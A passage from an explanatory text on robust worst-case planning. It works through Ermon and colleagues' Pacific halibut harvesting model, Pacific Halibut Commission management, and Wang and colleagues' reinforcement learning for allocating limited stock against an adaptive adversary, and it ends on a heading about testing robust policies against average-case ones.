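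The theorem of Ermon and colleagues states when $P$ is K-concave in every year. The fixed cost must be positive. For each $w$, the growth function must be concave and must not decrease as the remaining stock rises. The marginal cost $g$ must not rise with the stock, and it must not fall too steeply either. If $\bar x$ is the largest possible stock, the last condition is

$$\tau = \int_0^{\bar x} g(y)\,dy \;-\; \bar x\, g(\bar x) \;<\; K\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

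Here $\tau$ is the extra cost of catching the whole stock because fish become harder to find as the stock shrinks. In the induction, if $P$ is K-concave, then the value function is $(K+\tau)$-concave. Growth and nature's minimum don't increase the constant $K+\tau$, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. The next $P$ is therefore K-concave if $\gamma(K+\tau) < K$, which is the condition rearranged.

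### The numbers for Area 3A

The study covers Area 3A, one of the main regulatory areas, in the Gulf of Alaska. Ermon and colleagues took estimates of stock, catch and fishing effort for 1975 to 2007 from the annual reports of the International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which manages the fishery for Canada and the United States. With stocks in millions of pounds, their fitted growth function is

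$$f(z,w) = 0.85\,z + w\,\frac{0.543\,z}{1 + z/196.4}.$$

The first term is the fish that survive natural mortality, which they set at the commission's estimate of 15% a year. The second is *recruitment*, the addition of new fish, and only this term depends on $w$. Normal conditions correspond to $w = 1$, and the outcome set, also taken from the data, runs from 0.89 to 1.06.

The price is \$4.30 a pound, the fixed cost is \$5 million per harvest and the discount rate is 5%. The fitted marginal cost is proportional to $x^{-2.55}$, so it falls steeply as the stock $x$ grows. Catching one more pound costs about \$2.18 at the 1975 stock of 91 million pounds and \$0.40 at 177 million. Below about 70 million pounds, catching another pound costs more than it sells for.

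With these costs, the halibut model violates the theorem's last condition. A fixed cost of \$5 million and a discount rate of 5% require $\tau$ to be below \$250,000, but the fitted marginal cost rises so fast as the stock nears zero that $\tau$ is infinite. Even when restricted to stocks above 70 million pounds, where fishing can be profitable, $\tau$ is about \$170 million. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a two-threshold rule for halibut, but Ermon and colleagues found one when they solved the recursion numerically for a 33-year horizon, on a grid with steps of 250,000 pounds.

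In the first year, the thresholds are $s = 176.75$ and $S = 133$ million pounds. If the manager keeps using these thresholds and growth stays at its lowest, the 1975 stock in the model takes five years to pass the upper threshold, so the first harvest comes in the sixth year. After each harvest, the remaining 133 million pounds grow to 151, 170 and then 189 million, so the fishery stays closed for two years and opens in the third for a catch of about 56 million pounds. Under normal growth, it would open every second year.

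Ermon and colleagues compared this policy with two versions of past practice, assuming worst-case growth throughout. One harvests the share of the stock that the fishery actually took each year, and the other harvests the average share, 12.77%, every year. The robust policy earns \$905 million in discounted revenue, compared with \$707 million for the historical shares and \$652 million for the constant share. Ermon and colleagues describe the gain as about 35%, but by these figures it is 28% over the historical shares and 39% over the constant share.

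Part of the gain comes from selling off the stock in year 33, the end of the horizon, when the manager has no reason to leave any fish that are profitable to catch. This sell-off accounts for just under 8% of the robust policy's revenue. Ermon and colleagues therefore also tested a manager who plans each year as if 33 years remained. This policy never sells off the stock and earns \$874 million, still 24% more than the historical shares and 34% more than the constant share. It also closes the fishery periodically.

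### Nature always picks the lowest growth

In the reservoir, the worst inflow depended on the release, since both droughts and floods could do damage. In the halibut model, more fish are never worse for the manager. A manager with a larger stock can harvest in the same years, down to the same levels, and sell the additional fish at a profit. In years without a harvest, a larger stock simply stays larger. $V_{n-1}$ therefore never falls as the stock rises, and since $f$ rises with $w$,

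$$\min_{w \in W} V_{n-1}\bigl(f(z,w)\bigr) = V_{n-1}\bigl(f(z,\,0.89)\bigr).$$

The game has become an ordinary planning problem without uncertainty, for a stock whose recruitment is always 11% below normal. The upper end of the range, 1.06, has no effect on the policy or its guarantee. A planner could get the same policy from any deterministic harvesting model by entering a pessimistic growth rate.

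The lowest growth is also the worst case for the constant share, because a larger stock gives that policy a larger and cheaper catch. The comparison is therefore fair in testing both policies under their worst case, but it favours the robust policy because Ermon and colleagues optimised that policy for the same model and growth that they used to evaluate it. They took the constant share from history and didn't optimise it.

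Planning for slow growth doesn't necessarily make the manager leave more fish in the sea. Without a fixed cost, the best remaining stock is the one at which another pound is worth as much in the sea as on the boat:

$$p - g(z) = \gamma\,\bigl[p - g(f(z,w))\bigr]\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z,w).$$

With the halibut parameters, this gives about 149 million pounds for $w = 0.89$ and about 160 million for $w = 0.975$, the middle of the range. Leaving fish to grow is a poorer investment when growth is slow, so the pessimistic manager catches more.

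That would be dangerous if a small stock could collapse, but in this model a very small stock grows by about a third each year even under the lowest growth. The halibut model therefore leaves out the catastrophic depletion that Ermon and colleagues want to avoid. It could hardly include a total collapse that happens under every policy, because a maximin planner has to exclude such events, as the ecologist Boettiger points out.

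### Fixed cost or worst case?

Closures also appear in models that use ordinary probabilities instead of an adversary. Jaquette (1974), in *A Discrete-Time Population-Control Model with Setup Cost*, studied a randomly growing population and a manager who pays a fixed charge for each intervention, plus an amount proportional to the reduction. Dynamic programming gave the same kind of rule, in which the manager acts only when the population is above one level and then reduces it to a lower one.

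When the fixed cost is zero, the two thresholds are usually the same. The manager then harvests the stock down to a single target in every year it exceeds that target, a policy known as *constant escapement*. Reed's *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models* (1979) is about this policy, and Ermon and colleagues took their model of random recruitment from Reed.

Constant escapement would have been a more informative benchmark than a constant share. Ermon and colleagues treat the traditional policy as a two-threshold rule whose thresholds coincide, but constant share and constant escapement differ when the stock is depleted. A manager who always takes 12.77% fishes the 1975 stock immediately, when fish are scarce and expensive to catch, while one with an escapement target waits for the stock to recover.

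The paper doesn't include this comparison, but its equations and parameters are enough to calculate it. Suppose growth is at its lowest, and the manager lets the stock recover to about 150 million pounds and then harvests down to that level every year. This earns about 4% less than the policy with closures, and a quarter to a third more than the constant share, depending on whether the final sell-off counts. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from waiting for a depleted stock to recover and choosing a better target, with little added by the later closures.

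By the same calculation, that last 4% comes from lower fixed costs. Over an unlimited horizon, closing the fishery for two years out of three saves about \$55 million in discounted fixed costs and gives up about \$13 million of other profit. If the fixed cost were zero, annual harvesting would be about 1% ahead, even with the worst growth every year. The closures in this model therefore result from the fixed cost, not from worst-case planning.

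### The risk-sensitive study

A year after presenting the worst-case study, Ermon, Conrad and colleagues criticised its approach in *Risk-sensitive Policies for Sustainable Renewable Resource Allocation* (2011). They write that an average-case approach might be too optimistic, but that the worst case "is often too pessimistic". They also doubt the worst-case guarantee, because the planner has to estimate the range of growth conditions from data.

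Their alternative is to maximise an exponential utility of total revenue with a weight $\alpha$. Increasing $\alpha$ again moves the policy from average-case towards worst-case. This method requires probabilities, so they assume that growth conditions are independent from year to year and uniformly distributed between 0.89 and 1.06. They prove that a two-threshold rule is optimal for every positive $\alpha$ under the same limit on $\tau$, so this proof doesn't cover the fitted halibut costs either.

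The table gives discounted revenues over 33 years in millions of dollars, starting from the 1975 stock.

| Policy | Average growth conditions | Worst growth every year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-sensitive, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1,136.6 | 901.8 |
| Risk-sensitive, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1,135.8 | 902.4 |
| Risk-sensitive, $\alpha = 2$ | 1,134.8 | 904.0 |
| Worst-case | 1,129.4 | 905.1 |
| Historical shares | 964.9 | 706.9 |
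| Constant share | 907.1 | 651.8 |

The first column is an average over random growth conditions. The four optimised policies are almost equally good. Compared with the least risk-averse policy in the table, the worst-case policy earns 0.6% less revenue on average and 0.4% more in the worst case. All four close the fishery periodically, which is further evidence that closures don't depend on worst-case planning.

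These figures give little support to the complaint about pessimism, at least for halibut. The scenario is extremely pessimistic. With independent uniform conditions, the chance that all 33 years fall in the lowest tenth of the range is one in $10^{33}$. But the policy that prepares for it sacrifices almost nothing, because the range is so narrow. After a harvest down to 133 million pounds, next year's stock is 151 million under the lowest growth and 159 million under the highest. This 5% difference poses little risk to a manager who can observe the stock each year and adjust.

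The gap of about 17% between the worst-case policy and the historical shares is many times larger than any gap between policies with different attitudes to risk, so in this model optimising the harvest at all matters far more than the choice of criterion.

### What the model leaves out

**Uncertain stock size.** Both studies assume that the manager knows the stock exactly. IPHC (2026) estimates the coastwide spawning biomass, the total weight of mature females, at 166 million pounds, with a 95% interval from 113 to 272 million. A two-threshold rule is sensitive to errors of this size. If the manager has just harvested the stock down to 133 million pounds and then overestimates it by a third, the estimate is just above the upper threshold, so a manager following the rule would immediately reopen the fishery and take another 44 million pounds.

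Estimates of fish stocks have been too high before. The Pulitzer Center reports that Juan Valero, a biologist at the commission from 2008 to 2012, warned colleagues that a flawed model was overstating the strength of halibut stocks. Ermon and colleagues planned to extend their method to stocks that the manager can observe only partially.

A single year of growth slightly worse than 0.89 would hardly threaten the guarantee, which already assumes 33 bad years in a row. A permanent decline in growth would be more serious. The data behind the growth range end in 2007, but *Data overview and stock assessment for Pacific halibut* (Stewart, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stock has been in a low-productivity regime since 2006.

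In the model, Area 3A can sustain an annual catch of up to 18.6 million pounds under the lowest growth. From 2013 to 2026, the commission set limits for the area of between 9.08 and 17.07 million pounds, covering nearly all deaths from fishing. Those limits are policy decisions and don't measure growth directly. But the model's largest sustainable catch would fall to 9.08 million pounds only if recruitment were a third below normal, which is three times the shortfall that the outcome set allows.

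**Other areas and species.** The model treats the halibut of Area 3A as a separate population. IPHC (2026) summarises a genetic study of 731 fish from five spawning grounds. Researchers could assign fish to the correct area less than 33% of the time and concluded that the halibut form a single genetic group. If fish move between areas, boats elsewhere may catch some of the fish that a closure in Area 3A is meant to protect. The model also leaves out predators, prey and competitors. Ermon and colleagues list interacting species as a topic for later work because their proof handles only one stock.

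Closing the commercial halibut fishery wouldn't stop all the fishing either. Recreational fishing, subsistence fishing, and the halibut that boats discard while fishing for other species make up about 30% of the total 2026 limit for Area 3A (IPHC, 2026).

Starting from the 1975 stock, the robust policy would leave crews and processors without halibut for five years, and then for two out of every three years. Ermon and colleagues accept that such a policy would be practical only if different areas took turns being fished, so that total production stayed steady. They don't model this rotation, which would require boats to move between areas or owners to share the income.

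The model also favours closures by charging the fixed cost only in years with a harvest. This cost covers vessel repairs, licence and insurance fees, and mooring, much of which an owner has to pay even in a closed year. If owners had to pay all of it every year, closures would save none of it and annual harvesting would be slightly better.

The assumption of a fixed price is also optimistic. A single opening of Area 3A would produce about 56 million pounds of halibut, nearly twice the 2026 limit for the whole coast, and in the model all of it still sells for \$4.30 a pound.

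### How the commission sets harvests

Canada and the United States created the commission under a convention signed in 1923. According to *A hundred years of Pacific halibut management* (2024), the convention was the first international agreement on joint management of a marine fishery. In the early 2010s, managers still set catches as constant shares of the stock, but these shares were higher than the historical average in the study by Ermon and colleagues. *Pacific Halibut*, a background document on the fishery, gives target rates of 21.5% of the estimated stock for Area 3A and the areas south of it, and 16.125% for the areas further west.

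The current rule dates from December 2025. The *Harvest Strategy Policy* (IPHC, 2025) sets a reference level of fishing at which an average young fish would produce 43% as much spawning over its lifetime as it would without fishing. If the spawning biomass falls below 30% of its estimated unfished level, the rule reduces fishing gradually, and at 20% it stops all directed halibut fishing. Closures are only an emergency measure under this rule but are routine under the robust policy.

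The commission's objectives use probabilities instead of worst cases. The first is to keep the spawning biomass above 20% of the unfished level at least 95% of the time, and the second is to keep it at or above 36% at least half of the time. Only after meeting these two objectives does the commission try to maximise the catch while keeping annual changes small. Alternating between closures and large harvests would conflict with keeping those changes small. The commission tests candidate rules by simulating the stock and the fishery under many conditions, and has done so since 1968, according to *Understanding MSE and its role in the management of Pacific halibut* (Hicks, 2025).

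The rule produces a recommendation, and the commissioners then decide. For 2025, they cut the coastwide limit by 16% to 29.72 million pounds, and total deaths from fishing that year were the lowest in a century. At the start of 2026, the spawning biomass was an estimated 38% of its unfished level, so the rule allowed the full reference level of fishing, or 38.95 million pounds. The commissioners chose 29.33 million, about a quarter less.

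The commissioners had a table showing the risk of each option. Keeping the 2025 limit carried a 15% chance that the spawning biomass would decline over one year and an 18% chance over three. Any limit above 38.95 million pounds would have made a decline more likely than not. The scientists also listed risks that the calculations left out, including commercial catch rates at or near their lowest in 40 years and unpredictable ocean conditions. The commissioners exercised caution by setting the limit below the rule's recommendation, which didn't require them to specify a worst case.

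Bargaining between the two countries also affected the result. The 2026 decision left every American area's limit unchanged, including 9.08 million pounds for Area 3A, and cut Canada's by 7.2%. Bernton, citing multiple sources, reports that an American official had threatened sanctions on Canadian halibut exports if Canada's negotiators refused a reduction.

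## Allocating limited stock to requests that react to it

A shop that must sell its winter coats by spring has stock that only shrinks, and the most damaging customer depends on which coats are left. In the halibut model, by contrast, the stock grows back and nature's worst choice is always the lowest growth. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies problems like the shop's. A firm serves requests one at a time from stock it cannot replenish, and nature chooses each request after seeing what remains. The objective is reward, so the firm maximises it and nature minimises it.

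Real customers also react to stock, though not to hurt the firm. When a product sells out, some of its buyers switch to another, and news of a long wait affects which callers stay on the line. Instead of modelling each reaction, Wang and colleagues let nature pick any request from a list, which may depend on the period and the remaining stock. They suggest building the list from past requests at similar stock levels, from a forecast plus plausible alternatives, or from business rules about substitution.

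### The recursion when the firm sees the request first

Let $x$ be the remaining stock, $b$ the type of request, $B_k(x)$ nature's list in period $k$, and $U(x,b)$ the feasible ways of serving the request, including refusal. The highest revenue that the firm can guarantee is

$$V_k(x) = \min_{b \in B_k(x)}\; \max_{u \in U(x,b)}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r(x,u,b) + V_{k+1}(x')\bigr], \qquad V_{N+1} = 0,$$

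where $r$ is the revenue and $x'$ the stock afterwards. The expectation covers chance events after the firm's decision, such as whether a customer buys. Nature's minimum is on the outside because the firm sees the request before deciding, like a reservoir manager with a perfect forecast for one season.

One of the study's test problems is small enough to follow by hand. The firm has three units of a core resource, three units of a side resource, and six periods. It can serve each request in one of two ways or refuse it.

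| Request | More lucrative option | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible A | 8 for two core units | 6 for one side unit |
| Flexible B | 8 for two side units | 6 for one core unit |
| Hybrid | 7 for one unit of each | 5 for one core unit |

Suppose one period remains and the firm has one unit of each resource. It can earn 6 from either flexible request and 7 from a hybrid one. Nature therefore sends a flexible request, and the firm's guarantee is 6.

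The firm solves a separate maximisation for each type of request, which keeps the calculation manageable. In the usual robust form, the firm decides before nature does, so it would have to choose a plan that lists a response to every possible request. A shop with ten products in stock can show a customer any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ assortments, so with six types of customer there are $1{,}024^6$ plans for a single stock level, or about $10^{18}$. But a plan guarantees only the value of its worst response, and the response to one type never restricts the response to another. The shop can therefore find the best plan by choosing the best assortment for each type separately, which takes $6 \times 1{,}024 = 6{,}144$ evaluations.

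Nature's lists are rectangular by state, so the recursion is valid. The firm also has no need to randomise.

### The competitive ratio

Guaranteed revenue is a poor way to compare policies if demand might vanish. Suppose an airline has three seats, customers offer a fare of 1 or 2, and requests may stop at any time. Nature can send no requests at all, so every policy's guaranteed revenue is zero.

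Researchers therefore usually compare a policy with the *offline optimum*, the most that anyone could have earned knowing every request in advance. The *competitive ratio*, as Niazadeh and Udwani (2026), in *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation*, define it, is the smallest share of this optimum that a policy earns in any case. For a given stock, it is

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi) = \min_{b_1,\dots,b_N}\; \frac{\text{expected revenue of } \pi \text{ on } b_1,\dots,b_N}{\text{offline optimum for } b_1,\dots,b_N}.$$

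The airline can achieve a ratio of 2/3 by selling at most two seats at the low fare. If three low-fare customers come and nobody else does, it earns 2 out of a possible 3. If three high-fare customers come after them, it earns 4 out of a possible 6. Selling $k$ seats to the first three customers gives ratios of $k/3$ and $(6-k)/6$ in these two cases, and for any $k$ other than 2, one of these ratios is below 2/3.

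In *Toward Robust Revenue Management* (2009), Ball and Queyranne used competitive analysis to set such limits without demand forecasts. In *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information*, Ma, Simchi-Levi and Teo credit them with establishing the best possible competitive ratio for a single item sold at several fares.

The study by Wang and colleagues uses two other general rules as benchmarks. Golrezaei, Nazerzadeh and Rusmevichientong introduced *inventory balancing* in *Real-Time Optimization of Personalized Assortments* (2014) for a shop that chooses which products to show each customer. The shop multiplies each product's price by a factor that starts at 1 and falls as the product sells, then shows the assortment with the highest expected adjusted revenue. According to *Robustness of Online Inventory Balancing to Inventory Shocks* (2025), this achieves a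 ratio of $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, when stocks are large, and no rule can do better across all such problems. *Algorithms for Online Matching, Assortment, and Pricing with Tight Weight-dependent Competitive Ratios* (2019) extends the idea to products sold at several prices.

*Dual mirror descent*, from Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, suits firms whose requests use several resources. The firm keeps an internal price $\mu_j$ for each resource $j$ and picks the option with the highest revenue after subtracting the price of the resources it uses. In the simplest version, it then updates each price by

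$$\mu_j \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \mu_j + \eta\,(a_j - \rho_j)\bigr),$$

where $a_j$ is the amount that the chosen option uses, $\rho_j$ is the initial stock divided by the number of periods, and $\eta$ is a step size. Using more than the average available amount raises the price, and using less lowers it. If no request can use more than $\alpha$ times the average available amount of any resource, with $\alpha$ at least 1, the firm earns at least $1/\alpha$ of the offline optimum, minus an error. With a suitable step size, the error grows only with the square root of the number of periods, so it becomes negligible over a long horizon.

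### When hindsight is the wrong benchmark

Competitive-ratio analysis usually assumes that nature fixes the sequence of requests in advance. Wang and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when nature reacts to earlier sales decisions. A firm has one unit to sell over two periods. The first request is worth a small amount $e$, and the second is worth 1 if the firm has already sold the unit and 0 if it hasn't.

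If the firm accepts the first request with probability $p$, it earns $pe$ on average. The offline optimum is 1 for the sequence that follows a sale and $e$ for the one that follows a refusal, so the ratio is

$$\frac{pe}{p + (1-p)e} \;\le\; e,$$

because the denominator is at least $p$. The table shows the case $e = 0.1$.

| Chance of accepting | Expected revenue | Expected offline optimum | Ratio |
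|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Since $e$ can be arbitrarily small, no positive ratio holds for every problem of this kind. But accepting the first request is the best any firm can do against this nature. Its ratio is low because the benchmark saves the unit for a request worth 1, which arrives only if the firm has already used the unit. A firm that saved the unit would have received a worthless request. When requests react, a low ratio may therefore not measure the quality of a policy.

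The example depends on nature seeing the result of the firm's random choice. If nature had to fix the second request in advance, the firm could accept the first with probability $1/(2-e)$, or about 0.53, and secure a ratio of 0.53. Reacting doesn't help nature against a policy that never randomises and whose decisions have certain results, because nature can work out the future stock in advance. The airline's limit of two low-fare seats therefore still secures a ratio of 2/3 when nature watches every sale. Balseiro and colleagues note that their guarantees also hold against a nature that reacts, as long as it doesn't know the rule's internal random draws.

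A firm with a large stock can set aside part of it instead of tossing a coin, so the ratio is mainly in danger of collapsing for firms with few units. The ratio can also collapse when customers decide at random whether to buy, because nature then sees the result of a draw that the firm doesn't control.

Regret has a similar flaw, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. The standard definition for repeated decisions compares the learner's decisions with alternatives but keeps nature's reactions to the original decisions. A learner could even reduce its regret by provoking nature into making every alternative look bad. The paper's replacement, *policy regret*, lets nature react to the alternative decisions. But no learner can keep its average policy regret close to zero against every opponent with unlimited memory, because such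 an opponent can keep losses high forever in response to the first decision.

A decision can do the same kind of damage when used stock never returns. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a firm starts with $N-1$ units for $N$ periods. The first request uses all of them and pays nothing, and each later request pays 1 for one unit. A firm that accepts the first request loses $N-1$ in revenue, and no later decision can recover any of it.

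Guaranteed revenue uses no hindsight and correctly accounts for what nature sees. Suppose the capacity problem has one period left and the firm is equally likely to have a single core unit or a single side unit. If nature sees which unit the firm has, it can always send a flexible request that the firm cannot serve, so the guarantee is 0. If nature must choose without seeing the stock, its best choice is a hybrid request, which the firm can serve for 5 half of the time, so the guarantee is 2.5. A planner who ignored nature's ability to see the stock would overstate the guarantee.

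Like a fishery planner, though, the firm must exclude total collapse from the outcomes nature can choose. For planners who have a forecast of the request probabilities, Wang and colleagues offer a version that applies the Kullback-Leibler penalty when nature departs from that forecast.

### Two learners and a shared value estimate

The exact recursion needs a value for every combination of stock levels. In the study's larger problems, there are up to 10 million combinations per period for the shop and about 280 million for the firm with several resources. Wang and colleagues therefore train two policies by simulation. One allocates stock and the other plays nature. Both use the same estimate of the revenue still to come, given the stock, the request and the decision. Each round of training has four steps:

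1. Simulate many runs with the current policies.
2. Fit the shared value estimate to these runs, working backwards from the last period, and then freeze it.
3. Update nature's policy several times, raising the probability of requests that leave the firm with less than average.
4. Update the allocation policy once, raising the probability of decisions that earn more than average.

An update multiplies each probability by an exponential factor that is larger for choices that are better for the player, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Nature gets several updates so that it can adapt to the current allocation policy before that policy changes again. Freezing the estimate reduces the simulation needed. If nature gets $K$ updates, refitting the estimate before every update would take $K+1$ times as much simulation.

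Two learners' policies can keep cycling even if the average of their policies settles. A firm would use the latest policy rather than the average, so Wang and colleagues damp the cycles by adding a small bonus for randomness to both players' objectives. They prove that the latest policies then approach equilibrium at a geometric rate, up to an error that depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

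The bonus can reduce revenue. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the loss over $N$ periods is at most $\alpha N \ln(AB)$, where $A$ is the number of possible decisions and $B$ is the number of request types. For ten periods, 1,024 assortments and six types of customer, this limit is about $87\alpha$. The firm earns only about 6.4 in total in the matching test, so the limit guarantees a loss within 1% of revenue only if $\alpha$ is below 0.001.

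The proof covers policies stored in a table with an entry for every stock level. The large problems need neural networks, which generalise from common stock levels to rare ones. The guarantee then applies only if the networks are accurate at every stock level the firm might reach, and simulations may rarely visit some of these.

### Results against the general rules

The tests cover small and large versions of two problems, one for a shop and one for a firm that allocates the capacity of several resources. The small shop has three units of a product priced at 10, six units of one priced at 4, three types of customer and nine periods. The large shop has ten products, with one to four units of each, and six types of customer. The small capacity problem is the one in the earlier table. The large one has ten resources, with four to six units of each, and twenty types of request. Both large problems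 last ten periods. Nature can send any type of request in any period.

The table shows each policy's revenue against a nature that targets that policy. The general rule is inventory balancing for the shop and dual mirror descent for the capacity problem.

| Problem | Robust optimum | Learned, with tables | Learned, with networks | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 41.25 | 41.21 (99.9%) | 40.22 (97.5%) | 38.57 (93.5%) |
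| Small capacity | 20.00 | 19.99 (99.9%) | 19.79 (99.0%) | 15.00 (75.0%) |
| Large shop | unknown | – | 6.43 | 6.22 |
| Large capacity | unknown | – | 205.3 | 121.0 |

The worst cases are exact on the small problems. These tests show that the training works, but a firm with a problem this small wouldn't need it, because backward recursion finds the optimum directly.

On the large problems, the average gains over the general rules are 3.4% and 71%, but nature is itself a trained approximation. Wang and colleagues trained five versions of nature against each finished policy and reported the mean revenue, which is higher than the lowest of the five, and even the lowest would not be a guaranteed minimum. The comparison would also be unfair if training found one policy's weaknesses more easily than the other's. This bias could easily account for the 3.4% gain, which had a standard deviation of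 1.6 percentage points across training runs, but it is much less likely to account for the 71% gain.

Wang and colleagues also compared competitive ratios on fixed sequences, the standard the general rules were designed for. The learned policies had the higher ratio in five of six comparisons. Over every possible sequence, the policies stored in tables reached 0.88 in the small shop, against 0.85 for the general rules, and 0.62 against 0.59 in the small capacity problem. In the large capacity problem, dual mirror descent did better, with a ratio of 0.45 against 0.41 for the learned policy. The ratios for the large problems are the lowest among 10,000 random sequences, out of about 60 million possible ones for the shop and 10 trillion for the capacity problem, so the true ratios could be much lower.

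### How the general rules lose revenue

The main cause is that the firm uses scarce stock too early. In the small shop, a customer buys one of the displayed products or nothing, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. For customers who prefer the cheap product, the weights are 0.348 for the expensive product, 2.238 for the cheap one and 0.227 for buying nothing.

| Products shown | Buys the expensive one | Buys the cheap one | Expected revenue |
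|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive only | 61% | – | 6.05 |
| Both | 12% | 80% | 4.42 |

With full stock, inventory balancing doesn't adjust the prices, so the shop shows only the expensive product. This earns more from the first customer but uses scarce stock about five times as often. Nature exploits this by sending customers who prefer the cheap product first and those who want the expensive one later. By the start of period 6, the shop has 7% of its expensive stock left, compared with 21% under the learned policy, which shows the cheap product from the beginning.

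In the small capacity problem, dual mirror descent reaches its worst case after only two sales. Suppose the prices start at zero, the step size is 1.5, and a flexible A request comes first. The firm takes the option worth 8, which uses two core units. Since only half a core unit is available per period on average, the core price rises by $1.5 \times (2 - 0.5) = 2.25$. A hybrid request comes next. After subtracting the core price, the firm would gain 4.75 from the option worth 7 and 2.75 from the option worth 5, so it takes the first and uses its last core unit. Nature then sends only hybrid requests, none of which the firm can serve. Revenue stays at 15, and two side units go unused. Serving the first request with a side unit would have earned 6, and the hybrid requests would have added $7+7+5$, for a total of 25.

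The rule doesn't randomise and each decision has a deterministic result, so nature could have fixed this sequence in advance. The loss of a quarter of the robust optimum is therefore evidence against using dual mirror descent on very short problems, whether or not requests react.

In the large capacity problem, high internal prices also cause losses. Under dual mirror descent, the firm allocates almost nothing in period 4, although it has enough stock for about 86% of the service options. Heavy early use has raised the prices so far that few requests seem worth serving. A smaller step size might limit this price increase. The learned policy earns about 30 less than dual mirror descent in the first three periods and over 110 more in the remaining seven.

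### The case for general rules

The learned policy fits one set of products, prices and possible requests, and the firm must retrain it when these change. General rules need no training and no forecast of which requests will come, although inventory balancing needs the probability that each type of customer buys each product. Dual mirror descent often needs only one pass through the resources to update its prices, which matters for advertising platforms that make decisions in milliseconds.

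Dual mirror descent and inventory balancing also have guarantees that cover problems nobody has simulated. If requests are independent draws from an unknown distribution, dual mirror descent falls short of the offline optimum by an amount that grows only with the square root of the horizon. If an adversary corrupts some of the requests, the extra loss is at most proportional to the number corrupted. Balseiro and colleagues also prove that, over a long horizon, the firm never runs out of stock much before the end, whatever the sequence of requests. *Robustness of Online Inventory Balancing to Inventory Shocks* modifies inventory balancing so that it keeps the ratio of $1-1/e$ for large stocks even when stock levels change unexpectedly.

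The tests by Wang and colleagues involve at most ten periods and six units of any item, so these guarantees are of little use there. In the small capacity problem, the error terms in the guarantee for dual mirror descent exceed 36, the most that the firm's six units could earn, so the guarantee is empty. A firm with a few valuable units and a short season has good reason to compute a plan for its own problem, and an exact one if it can. For an advertising platform with millions of requests a day, the general rules have much stronger guarantees, and these tests don't show whether a learned policy would still do better.

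## Robust and average-case policies compared in tests

In the request-allocation tests, each policy faced a nature that targeted it. Most managers also want to know how a robust policy performs when nature isn't adversarial. Comparing the policies inside a model can't show this, because the robust policy always has the best worst-case value over its own uncertainty set, and the average-case policy always has the best mean under its own nominal distribution. Tests are informative when they run both policies on inflows, prices or demand data that weren't used to build either policy.

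### What a fair test needs

The analyst must build every policy from one part of the data and test it on the rest. With a simulator, they build the policies from one sample and test them on a fresh one. Every policy should face the same test sequences, so that one doesn't score better just because its tests included a run of wet years.

The policies should also have the same information when they act. In *InFlow*, Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues (2026) simulated a hydropower reservoir with weekly releases. Choosing each release before learning that week's inflow raised the average yearly cost by 5.8%. That is more than the largest difference in mean cost they found between robust and average-case policies, so a small mismatch in information could decide which policy looks better.

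The size of the uncertainty set needs similar care. An analyst who tries ten radii on the test years and reports the best one has tuned the robust policy to the test data. Analysts usually avoid this by holding back part of the training data and using it to choose the radius. The average-case policy often has settings of its own, such as how heavily to weight recent years, and these should be chosen the same way.

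A test should report the mean, the average over the worst tenth of periods, and the worst result. The average over the worst tenth is steadier than the worst result, which is a single observation and can change a lot from one test to the next.

### The price of robustness and the cost of estimation error

Write $C_p(\pi)$ for the expected cost of policy $\pi$ when the disturbances follow the distribution $p$. The average-case policy $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ minimises $C_q$ for the nominal distribution $q$. If $q$ is correct, no policy has a lower mean cost. The *price of robustness* is the relative increase in mean cost from using the robust policy instead:

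$$\frac{C_q(\pi_{\text{rob}}) - C_q(\pi_{\text{avg}})}{C_q(\pi_{\text{avg}})} \;\ge\; 0.$$

It was 100% in the two-season reservoir, where the mean cost rose from 0.3 to 0.6, and below 1% in the halibut model.

In practice the manager has only an estimate of $q$. Suppose that the estimated cost $\hat C(\pi)$ of each fixed policy is right on average. The manager picks the policy with the lowest estimate, and

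$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_\pi \hat C(\pi)\bigr] \;\le\; \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat C(\pi)\bigr] = \min_\pi C(\pi).$$

The lowest estimate is therefore too low on average, because the minimum tends to fall on a policy whose cost the record happens to understate. *Robust Data-Driven Dynamic Programming*, by Hanasusanto and Kuhn, points out that the backward recursion makes this worse. Each period's estimate includes the optimistic costs of the period after it, so the bias grows towards the start of the horizon. In an example with a known true distribution, the estimated cost of the optimised decision was clearly too low and approached the true cost slowly as the sample grew. The estimated cost of the robust decision showed no such bias.

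Estimation error raises the manager's actual costs in the two-season reservoir. From a full reservoir, releasing two units costs 3 in a drought, and releasing one costs 2 in a flood. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 for a drought (inflow 0), 0.6 for an inflow of 1, and 0.3 for a flood (inflow 2). Releasing two units is then best, with an expected cost of 0.30. But if the manager has only ten years of records, about one record in five makes releasing one unit look better. Averaged over all possible ten-year records, a manager who trusts the observed frequencies expects a cost of 0.23 but incurs 0.36.

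A robust manager with the same ten years of data might use a total variation set with 95% confidence. The set's radius is almost 0.5, so the manager usually releases one unit. The table compares the two managers under two possible true distributions.

| True probabilities of inflows 0, 1, 2 | Best possible cost | Average-case manager | Robust manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
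| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Estimation error makes the average-case manager's decisions erratic, while the robust manager tends to hold water back. Even then, the robust manager has the lower mean cost only if droughts are common enough to justify that caution.

### Long records and short ones

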